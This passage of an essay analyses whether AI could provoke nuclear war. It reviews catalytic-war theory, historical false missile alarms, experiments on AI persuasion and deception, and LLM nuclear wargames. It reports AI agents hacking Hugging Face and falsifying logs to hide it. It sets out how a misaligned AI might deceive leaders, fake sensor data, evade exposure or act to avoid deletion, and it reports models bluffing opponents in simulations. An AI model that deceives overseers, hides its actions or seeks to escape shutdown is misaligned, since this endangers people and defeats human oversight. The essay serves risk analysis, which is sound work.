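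VOA described two incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither target was protected like a missile silo, but an isolated network would be less safe if an attacker that got inside could also falsify the logs that defenders use to detect break-ins.

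The RAND researchers' judgement that strict safeguards "at present" prevent AI from causing nuclear use seems reasonable for existing systems, but it is much harder to extend to a superintelligence. Governments keep the details of their safeguards secret, so outsiders can't estimate how many flaws remain. Most public information also concerns the United States, while an AI that wanted to start a war could choose among nine nuclear states and would need only one with inadequate safeguards.

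Even a superintelligent AI couldn't practice the attack on the real system without risking discovery, and a copy would be only as accurate as its information about a secret design. A failed attempt might lead governments to search for the AI and switch it off. It would therefore have good reason to wait, if it could, until it was nearly certain of success.

A superintelligence would probably find it easier to deceive the people who run a launch system than to defeat its random codes and physical keys. Technicians install the updates, officers keep the codes, and a president can order a launch without anyone breaking in. An AI that could get past the other safeguards by fooling the staff might find it easier to deceive the one person allowed to order a launch.

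## Could an AI lead governments into nuclear war by deceiving them?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that an out-of-control AI that saw people as obstacles to its goals might "convince people to initiate nuclear war, including by hacking into early warning systems". In the AFP report, which Geo News published as *Doomsday tech* (2026), he stressed that such fears don't concern current systems. Over the next year or two, he expects more danger from people misusing AI, for example in a terrorist attack.

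Russell's caveat applies to an AI that tries to cause a war. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could help start one without malicious intent, by overwhelming leaders with information and speeding up a crisis.

Russell gave no probability for a war started by deception, and he thinks people would struggle to guess a superintelligence's methods. He says chimpanzees probably couldn't list all the ways humans could wipe them out. But people have studied this method. By 1960, strategists were writing about how to trick two nuclear powers into a war, and they found good reasons why it would be hard.

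### Catalytic war

In a catalytic war, one country provokes others into fighting and hopes to come out unharmed, much as a catalyst starts a chemical reaction without being changed by it. Herman Kahn (1960), a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the usual version, in which a country that ranks third, fourth or fifth in the world arranges for the top two to destroy each other and so moves up two places. Catherine the Great of Russia did something similar in 1791, when she tried to draw Austria and Prussia into a conflict with revolutionary France so that she could act freely elsewhere.

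The provoker has to stay hidden, because two great powers that discovered the deception would have good reason to stop fighting each other and punish the provoker. Kahn thought this risk was so great that it was difficult to believe any government would take it. He gave more weight to a second objection, that the United States and the Soviet Union would probably build slow-reacting systems "with a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war. A determined provoker with enough resources might still succeed. But Kahn put catalytic war last in a list of five ways a nuclear war could begin, ordered roughly by probability, and he thought even accidents, which came first, were improbable.

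Kahn took desperate countries more seriously than ambitious ones. If India were losing a war with China, it might want the United States to attack China and wouldn't much care how it brought that about. Or China, hard pressed over Taiwan, might tell the Soviet Union that China was going to strike the United States the next day, and that the Americans would then hit the Soviet Union too. In this second case, China acts openly and only has to convince its ally that staying out is no longer possible.

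In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, Kahn (1962) wrote that the spread of nuclear weapons would make it easier for an attacker to hide. If missiles from a submarine destroyed two of a country's cities, its government might be unable to tell who had fired them, and an obvious suspect would make the real attacker safer. Kahn also imagined a large power faking a missile launch by a smaller country as an excuse to disarm that country. By then the idea was familiar enough for the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* to publish Donald Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962).

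An AI could have either of Kahn's motives. An ambitious AI might want the governments that could control it to ruin each other, though a war would put its own data centres at risk. An AI facing deletion would be closer to Kahn's desperate country. Fear of retaliation might restrain an AI less than a government, because the AI has no cities to lose. However, people could still find the computers it runs on and switch them off.

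### Johnson's case for taking it seriously again

Many strategists came to regard catalytic war as unworkable. Johnson (2021) argues in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that technology has made it more plausible. A terrorist group that could never build a nuclear bomb might now find it easier to provoke a nuclear-armed state.

James Johnson summarises the argument in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. In his scenarios, the provoker is a government or a group of people that uses AI as a tool. In one, a state hires hackers to make a fake video of another country's commanders planning a first strike, and the video reaches a rival's intelligence system. In another, the provoker deceives two states at once, and each blames the other.

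Johnson thinks several changes since the Cold War have made deception easier. Analysts receive more data than they can check. Nuclear command systems are becoming more automated, and their operators may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt. Forged sound and pictures are also getting cheaper and better. In a crisis, leaders expect the worst of their rival and have less time to ask where a report came from. He cites research suggesting that whether people believe a fake depends more on their existing beliefs than on their gullibility. A crude forgery that confirmed a president's fears could therefore do more harm than a perfect one that contradicted them.

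Johnson identifies real weaknesses, but he doesn't estimate how often a deception would get past them. He says several times that such an event is easy to imagine, for example during the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan. That is weak evidence that it is likely. He also accepts that his scenarios could end differently if software exposed the forgery or the accused government convinced its rival of its innocence through a private channel.

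### What happened when warning systems were wrong

No one is publicly known to have deliberately faked a nuclear attack to fool a state's warning system. But these systems have given false alarms, and there are records of how officials reacted.

On 9 November 1979, screens showed a large Soviet missile attack at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters that controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the plane from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war took off without the president on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, and leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, when satellite data showed no missiles.

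The declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) suggest that software for testing NORAD's computers, which simulated a Soviet attack, had got into the live display, although the press heard that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff couldn't reproduce the failure. This is the false alarm most like a deception, because somebody had designed the simulation to resemble a real attack.

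Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, told a story of a false warning that convinced a senior official the United States was under attack. A military aide, William Odom, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back, but he waited for confirmation before calling President Jimmy Carter. In a second call, Odom said there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Brzezinski hadn't woken his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive connects this story with the November alarm, while Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980.

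The false alarm on that June night did happen. NORAD's computers regularly sent out messages listing the number of incoming missiles as 000, and a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The messages showed two submarine missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, but the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, so commanders called off the alert. When NORAD ran the computers for three more days to find the fault, the error came back and set off another alert.

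In these cases, the errors came from the computers that passed on the sensors' data. On 3 October 1979, however, a sensor made the error when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook an object from space for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Odom got the call about this alert too, at four in the morning. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he says it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

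The best-known false alarm happened in a bunker outside Moscow on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was watching for American launches when a satellite system reported one and rated the report as highly reliable. Petrov knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service only months earlier, and he told the duty officer it was a false alarm. Then the system reported four more missiles. According to the World Economic Forum, technicians couldn't find them on radar or through telescopes, and Petrov couldn't see why the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He again reported a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as missiles.

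Petrov relied partly on a second kind of sensor, radar, and partly on his idea of what a real attack would look like. A deceiver who understood his reasoning would have shown him more than five missiles, but faking radar data to match would have been much harder.

In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators feared that it was a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. Within minutes, officers could see that the rocket wasn't heading for Russia. Accounts differ on how seriously Yeltsin took the alarm. A deceptive AI could do similar harm without faking any data, by withholding a reassuring message.

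### False reports that reached leaders

In 2016, a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by warning Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry then said publicly that the story was fictitious.

Asif, a minister in a nuclear-armed government, answered a threat before finding out whether it was real. Nobody had to hack into anything to provoke him, and there is no sign that AI wrote the story. But he only tweeted. He couldn't order a launch by himself, Israel and Pakistan weren't in a military confrontation, and the Israelis had time to correct the mistake. The case shows that a false report can get a leader to say something rash, which is far less than getting him to fire a missile.

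Johnson's other examples are weaker. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States took seriously a false report that a Soviet attack was imminent, but Johnson attributes this to poor checking rather than deception. In 2017, a video on Russian social media claimed that an American bomber had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. Johnson calls the video a deepfake (a forgery made with AI), but he doesn't report that any government acted on it.

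### Why the political situation matters more than the alarm

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the effects of an alarm and a crisis combine. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. Suppose also that in peacetime, an attack is under way during 1 in 10,000 checks.

A million checks would include 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 1,100 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean a 9% chance of attack. Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 100. A million checks would then include 10,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 9,900 of them and give 990 false alarms, so the same alarm would mean a 91% chance of attack.

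The sensor works equally well in both cases, and only the leader's belief about the rival differs. An AI that could create that belief wouldn't need to tamper with the sensor, because it could wait for an ordinary false alarm.

A second sensor of the same quality, which works independently, changes these figures a great deal.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one sensor gives an alarm | If the second sensor shows nothing |
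|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 91% |

In the first two rows, the second sensor keeps the estimated chance of an attack low, although even 9% would be alarming for a president to face for ten minutes. It fails in the last row, where a leader who already thinks an attack is as likely as not should still put the chance at 91% after the sensors disagree.

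The example assumes that leaders reason correctly about probability, which people often don't. Someone who hears that a sensor catches 99% of attacks may conclude that an alarm is 99% likely to be real, even in peacetime. A false signal would then be more persuasive than the table suggests.

Sensors also detect only missiles already launched. A leader who believes that a rival will strike tomorrow may strike today, even though the sensors show no attack. Kahn described how two governments could get into this position without either wanting a war, since each might attack only because it expected the other to. But he put this low on his list too, because he believed that leaders who are consciously in control will usually hold back and accept the risk of waiting.

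Creating such a belief from nothing would also be difficult, because governments have diplomats, spies and satellite photographs and know a good deal about what their rivals want. A deceptive AI would be more likely to succeed by exaggerating a real crisis somewhat than by inventing one, so its opportunities would depend partly on how often governments get into crises on their own.

### What would stand in the way

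Independent sensors are the best protection in the historical record. An AI would have to falsify the satellite and radar data so that they matched. The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 ended because officers could see the data directly from the sensors. If all the data came through one AI system, officers would lose much of that protection even if the sensors stayed independent.

Staff who know that the machines make mistakes are another obstacle. After the 1980 false alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more of them, but argued that "human safeguards" left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". But Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the same events, argues that if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation, nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse.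 Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser at the time, thought there was a "complacency" about handling false alerts.

Deception is also less effective when leaders know it is possible. In the crisis version of the example, suppose the leader thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody has tampered with the sensor so that it always shows an attack. An alarm then means a 48% chance of attack, down from 91%. But the leader would doubt a real alarm just as much.

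Kahn's second objection, that the systems are slow and have many stops, is somewhat weaker now. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became a critic of American nuclear planning, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when planners adopted an option to launch while an attack was under way. Before that, he said, commanders expected to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Kahn himself thought in 1960 that commanders must wait for confirmation before doing anything they couldn't undo.

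Rival governments can also talk to each other. Washington and Moscow have had a direct link since 1963, and a 1976 agreement, published by the National Security Archive, set out how they would send each other urgent messages about nuclear incidents. A call could expose a deception within minutes if the accused government could point to evidence its rival could check. A denial alone would be less convincing, because a government about to attack would also deny it.

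A message's effect depends partly on relations between the two governments. After the November 1979 false alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", and the Soviets complained about the reply, even though both sides knew by then that the alarm was false.

Kahn saw a further problem with communication. Suppose an American submarine accidentally fired missiles at the United States, and its commander reported the mistake before they landed. The American government would know the launch was an accident, but it couldn't be sure whether the Soviets knew, or whether they would wait to find out. It might feel pressure to strike first in case the Soviets didn't wait. Similarly, a government that discovered an AI's deception would still have to convince its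 rival in time.

A failed attempt could also expose the AI. Suppose each attempt had a 2% chance of starting a war and a 20% chance of exposing the AI, and otherwise had no effect. An AI that kept trying until one or the other happened would be exposed ten times out of eleven. The two governments would then have a good reason to cooperate against it.

That calculation depends on investigators recognising a deception, and the events of 1980 give reason to doubt that they would. Brown reported to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. Engineers who are used to faults they can't fully explain might mistake a deception for another such fault.

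On the other hand, an AI would have to fool only one of the two governments. If that government launched, the other would see real missiles, as the Russians do in *Terminator 2*, and the AI would not need to lie again.

None of the false alarms led to a launch, which is good evidence that the checks can cope with accidents. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which, unlike a faulty chip, could choose when to fake an attack and study the officer on duty. Even so, an AI that faked an attack would face checks that governments designed to catch false warnings. It would face fewer checks if it influenced leaders' beliefs about their rivals over weeks or months, as an adviser does. Radar can show that a report of incoming missiles is false, but it can't disprove a forecast that the other side will attack next week.

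## How well can AI systems persuade people, and would that work on leaders?

To make a leader expect an attack next week, an AI would have to persuade him or his advisers. In experiments with tens of thousands of participants, researchers have measured how well AI systems change people's minds. Most participants were members of the public discussing ordinary political issues, so the results are better evidence of how well AI systems argue than of how a president would respond.

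### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with unusually persuasive people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically spent about 14 minutes in a text chat with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The partner was either a human or a leading AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how much higher participants' agreement was after the chat than the control group's.

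| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, no individual human in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it,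 compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of humans.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

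An older model, Llama 3.1 405B, was about level with experienced human debaters in *This House Debates AI*, winning 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 of them. But the raters judged who had argued better, so the win rate doesn't measure whether the model changed their minds.

### Why the AI systems did better

The AI systems' main advantage seems to be speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human message length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims they made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more.

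An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), had pointed to the same explanation. In the study, AI models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual never added more than one point.

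The evidence that AI persuades people better by tailoring its arguments to them became weaker in September 2026. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate each other or GPT-4 in short online debates. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, such as age and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human without them 64.4% of the time. The paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, but an *Author Correction* (Salvi and colleagues, 2026) identified an error in that calculation. The corrected difference could plausibly be due to chance.

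These results don't show how well an AI could tailor its arguments to a particular president. A foreign intelligence service would have far more information about him than his age and party, and an AI that handled his correspondence might have even more.

The larger study also found that greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Yet when the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. The errors therefore look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed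 their minds.

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied. This is worrying for a government that relies on its staff to notice when an AI is misleading them, although intelligence analysts have more practice at checking claims than survey participants do.

Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 study, researchers questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

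### Argument, deception and trust

An AI could influence a leader by arguing for a policy, by giving false information, or by serving for months as an adviser the leader relies on. The experiments described so far mostly tested persuasion by argument. Participants heard a case for a policy and could reject it if they found it weak. The arguments included some false claims, but the aim was to change participants' opinions about what the government should do.

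In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested deception about facts more directly. They gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Most quiz takers chatted with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human partners earned money when they succeeded. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human.

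Some of those people would have got the question wrong anyway, so the 45.7% overstates the effect of deception. The gap of about ten points between Claude and the humans is more informative, because it shows that a model from 2024 could mislead people better than paid humans could, even though the quiz takers had money at stake and knew their partner's advice might be unhelpful.

Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, which didn't happen with the human partners. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. An AI that gave honest and useful advice for years and lied only once, when it mattered, would avoid this problem, but the quiz didn't test that strategy.

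None of these experiments measured influence built up over months, which is hard to estimate from a single conversation. Suppose each conversation moves a leader by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month. If the effects add up and fade at a constant rate, one conversation a month would eventually leave the leader about 17 points from where he started, measured just after each conversation, and one a week would leave him about 50 points away. But the effects may not add up, because the tenth conversation might only repeat the arguments of the first. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research.

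An AI adviser also wouldn't necessarily change a leader's views just by discussing politics. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for one side shifted people's attitudes, but models that discussed the topic naturally had no measurable effect. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about a misaligned AI, which might argue for one side without being told to.

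### From survey participants to a head of state

In the 2026 experiments, the experts were persuaders and the audience was ordinary survey participants, so the results don't show that an AI can persuade experts. There is a small hint that knowledge helps people resist AI persuasion, since the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

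Very few studies have tested how AI influences officials or military officers. The 117 Members of Parliament in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment responded to an imaginary Russian threat, and no AI tried to change their minds. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, 2026) is the closest to a study of officers. It tested 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

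The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Military training may explain the difference, but so may greater experience with AI, since the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The AI gave its answer without arguing for it, and the cadets could check the aircraft's shape against a guide, whereas a president can't check a forecast of Chinese intentions that way.

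**Prior beliefs.** Leaders usually have firm views about their rivals, and firm views are harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could change voters' choice of candidate. In the American part of the study, about six minutes with an AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The policy experiments produced a much larger shift of 13 points, although their conversations were also longer. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 with personal facts about its opponents had no statistically clear advantage over humans on the topics where people's opinions were strongest.

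But an AI might also try to strengthen what a leader already believes, and then even a modest push could be disastrous. Suppose a president would order a strike only if he thought there was at least a 90% chance that missiles were coming, and an AI could raise his estimate by 13 points. Going from 80% to 93% would lead him to strike, while going from 20% to 33% would not. The 13 points are only for illustration, since points on an opinion scale aren't probabilities.

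Participants in the donation experiment could give away at most £1. Higher stakes give people a reason to think harder and ask for confirmation, and people don't always act on what they believe. A false warning convinced Zbigniew Brzezinski that the United States had to retaliate, but he still waited for a second report. But a leader who fears losing his missiles if he waits may see high stakes as a reason to act quickly.

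Survey participants heard only one side of the argument. A president normally hears from generals, diplomats and intelligence officers, some of whom have worked with him for years. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that the AI systems' advantage may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. A trusted defence secretary who disagreed with the AI could therefore be a serious obstacle.

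An adviser would be less of an obstacle to an AI manipulating a leader if he got his own information from the same AI. Several advisers who each read a different summary by one system can seem to confirm each other when they are all repeating a single source. A leader who distrusts his staff, or who has replaced independent people with loyal ones, is also easier to isolate.

A short deadline would take away the main advantage AI systems had in the experiments. A president with less than ten minutes to decide would probably be listening to a briefing, not reading a long series of 300-word messages. People also speak much faster than the debaters could type, so a human adviser could make many more points on a conference call than in a text chat. Researchers have not yet tested whether AI systems would still be more persuasive than people in spoken debate.

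A deadline would also leave less time to check what the AI said. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may already have given participants less chance to think of objections. An AI might do best to shape a leader's beliefs about a rival in the months before a crisis, then say very little once the crisis began.

An AI would also need access to the leader, and few strangers can start a 14-minute conversation with a head of state. But it could reach analysts, speechwriters and junior officials through the ordinary software they use, and influence a president through the memos they write. These staff also resemble the survey participants more than a president does, so the experiments are somewhat more relevant to them.

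### Is there a limit to persuasion?

A superintelligence would by definition be far better at persuasion than the best humans, but we can't infer from that how much persuasion is possible. Even the best possible chess player can't win from a hopeless position. If the listener limits persuasion, a much more intelligent speaker might do only a little better than today's models.

There is some evidence for such a limit. World-class debaters with coaching, research time and cash prizes moved people only five points more than random members of the public. The 2025 study found that training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its effect. If that trend continued, adding 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories of communication that imply hard psychological limits on persuasion.

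Reading speed may also limit how much AI systems can persuade people. When the systems made about three times as many claims, their effect grew by about four points. Another tripling might add about four more, but the AI would have to write nearly 6,000 words in a 14-minute chat, or about 400 words a minute, which is faster than most people read.

These estimates all assume that a superintelligence would persuade people in the way current models do, but the 2025 study gives a reason to doubt this. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably about the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. That is more than the predicted gain from using a hundred times as much computing power. Better training methods could therefore increase persuasiveness much faster than the trend in model size suggests.

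Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. If the last explanation is right, an AI that could pick out that argument in advance wouldn't need to write 6,000 words, and reading speed would hardly limit it. Current models don't seem to be good at this, since tailoring adds so little, but a superintelligence might be.

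Even if there were a firm limit to what arguments could persuade a leader to do, false information could still mislead them. A leader who refuses to be talked into attacking a peaceful neighbour may be willing to strike one they believe is about to attack.

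## What do today's models choose in simulated nuclear crises?

An AI that can persuade leaders is more dangerous if it tends to recommend attacking. Researchers have tested what language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) would recommend by putting them in charge of imaginary countries or asking them to advise real ones.

Two studies from 2024 gave early cause for concern. Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases their arms races ended in nuclear use, according to a summary by Jensen and colleagues. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered the models' choices. The main studies from 2026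 had no human players, so they can't show whether newer models are more warlike than people.

### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known of these studies, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Their crises included a race for rare minerals and a plot to overthrow one of the governments.

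On each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, announces what it intends to do, and separately chooses what it will actually do. Both sides move at once, so neither sees the other's announcement until the turn is over. The models choose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn's "ladder" of escalation. Eight of the actions are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The others run from returning to pre-crisis positions, through protests and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

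The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached four points on the ladder.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of those and GPT-5.2 in nine, a difference that could easily be chance. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

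No model chose any of the eight concessions, though models that were losing sometimes became less violent. The mildest action the models took was returning their forces to where they had been before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

Only Gemini deliberately chose full strategic war. It did so once, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been told that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 reached the same level twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Under Payne's rules, any move from nuclear signalling upwards has a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally landing one to three steps higher on the ladder, and only the side that made the move knows it was an accident.

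A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents only ever make a move more aggressive. It also criticises Payne for writing that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach the top of the ladder, when by his own account it never chose to. Both objections are fair, and the first also affects the figures for tactical use. Firing a tactical weapon is three steps above moving such weapons towards the front, so a model that meant only to move them could be recorded as having fired one. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and Payne doesn't report how many of the first nuclear strikes were accidental.

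### Bluffing

Payne separated announcements from actions to measure deception. Claude's actions low on the ladder matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the range that includes nuclear demonstrations, threats and the first tactical strikes, it acted more aggressively than it had announced in 70% of cases. Payne thinks Claude built trust while the stakes were low and exploited it later. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall, and it sometimes went beyond them at every level of the ladder, so its opponents had less reason to trust it.

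Payne's most dramatic example of deception is weaker, because GPT-5.2 did what it had announced. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a full nuclear attack on Gemini, which Payne writes was GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation. On that nineteenth turn, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a campaign of tactical strikes, and an accident turned it into an attack on cities. Gemini was still surprised, since it had predicted a conventional offensive.

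Claude's pattern is more relevant to whether an AI would deliberately manipulate governments, because it shows that a model can mislead an opponent without being told to. However, the game invited bluffing by requiring both an announcement and an action, which could differ. A model that bluffs in a game may be honest outside it, so Payne's games can't show how Claude would treat a government that relied on it for advice.

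### Where does the 95% come from?

Most people who heard about the tournament heard that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported 20 games out of 21. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gave the same percentage for signalling, which is much milder than use, so reporters might seem to have mistaken threats for strikes.

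Payne uses the 95% figure for both nuclear signalling and tactical nuclear use. In his results, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did so in 95% of games. Later, discussing the taboo against nuclear weapons, he writes that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use and 76% reached threats of strategic strikes. In his summary for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), he calls nuclear use "near-universal".

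The share of games with nuclear use is higher than any single model's rate because a game counts if either side reaches that level. The three models' rates add up to 32 cases among the 42 sides in the 21 games, which is consistent with nuclear use in 20 games. The remaining game must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

The press therefore reported Payne's figure accurately, but he defines use loosely. He counts every action at or above a tactical strike on the ladder, including two threats to destroy cities that don't involve firing anything. Claude once explained that it had chosen such a threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". Payne mentions three times when a state apparently made such a threat before either side had fired a nuclear weapon. If these came from three different games and neither side fired later,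 the share of games with a nuclear strike would fall to 17 out of 21, or 81%, which is still very high.

Some coverage got the results wrong. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported that tactical nuclear weapons were used in about 75% of games, which is close to the average of the three models' separate rates. It also reported that no model had voluntarily chosen all-out war, although Gemini had.

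The 95% figure is a share of games, and reading it as a share of decisions is a bigger misunderstanding. According to the LessWrong post's estimate from one of Payne's charts, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or something higher in at most 11% of its moves. Games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one strike. Even with a 2% chance per choice, 47% of games would. Real choices aren't independent, because one strike often provokes another, but when games are long, even a fairly rare choice will appear in a large share of them.

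### What the game rewarded

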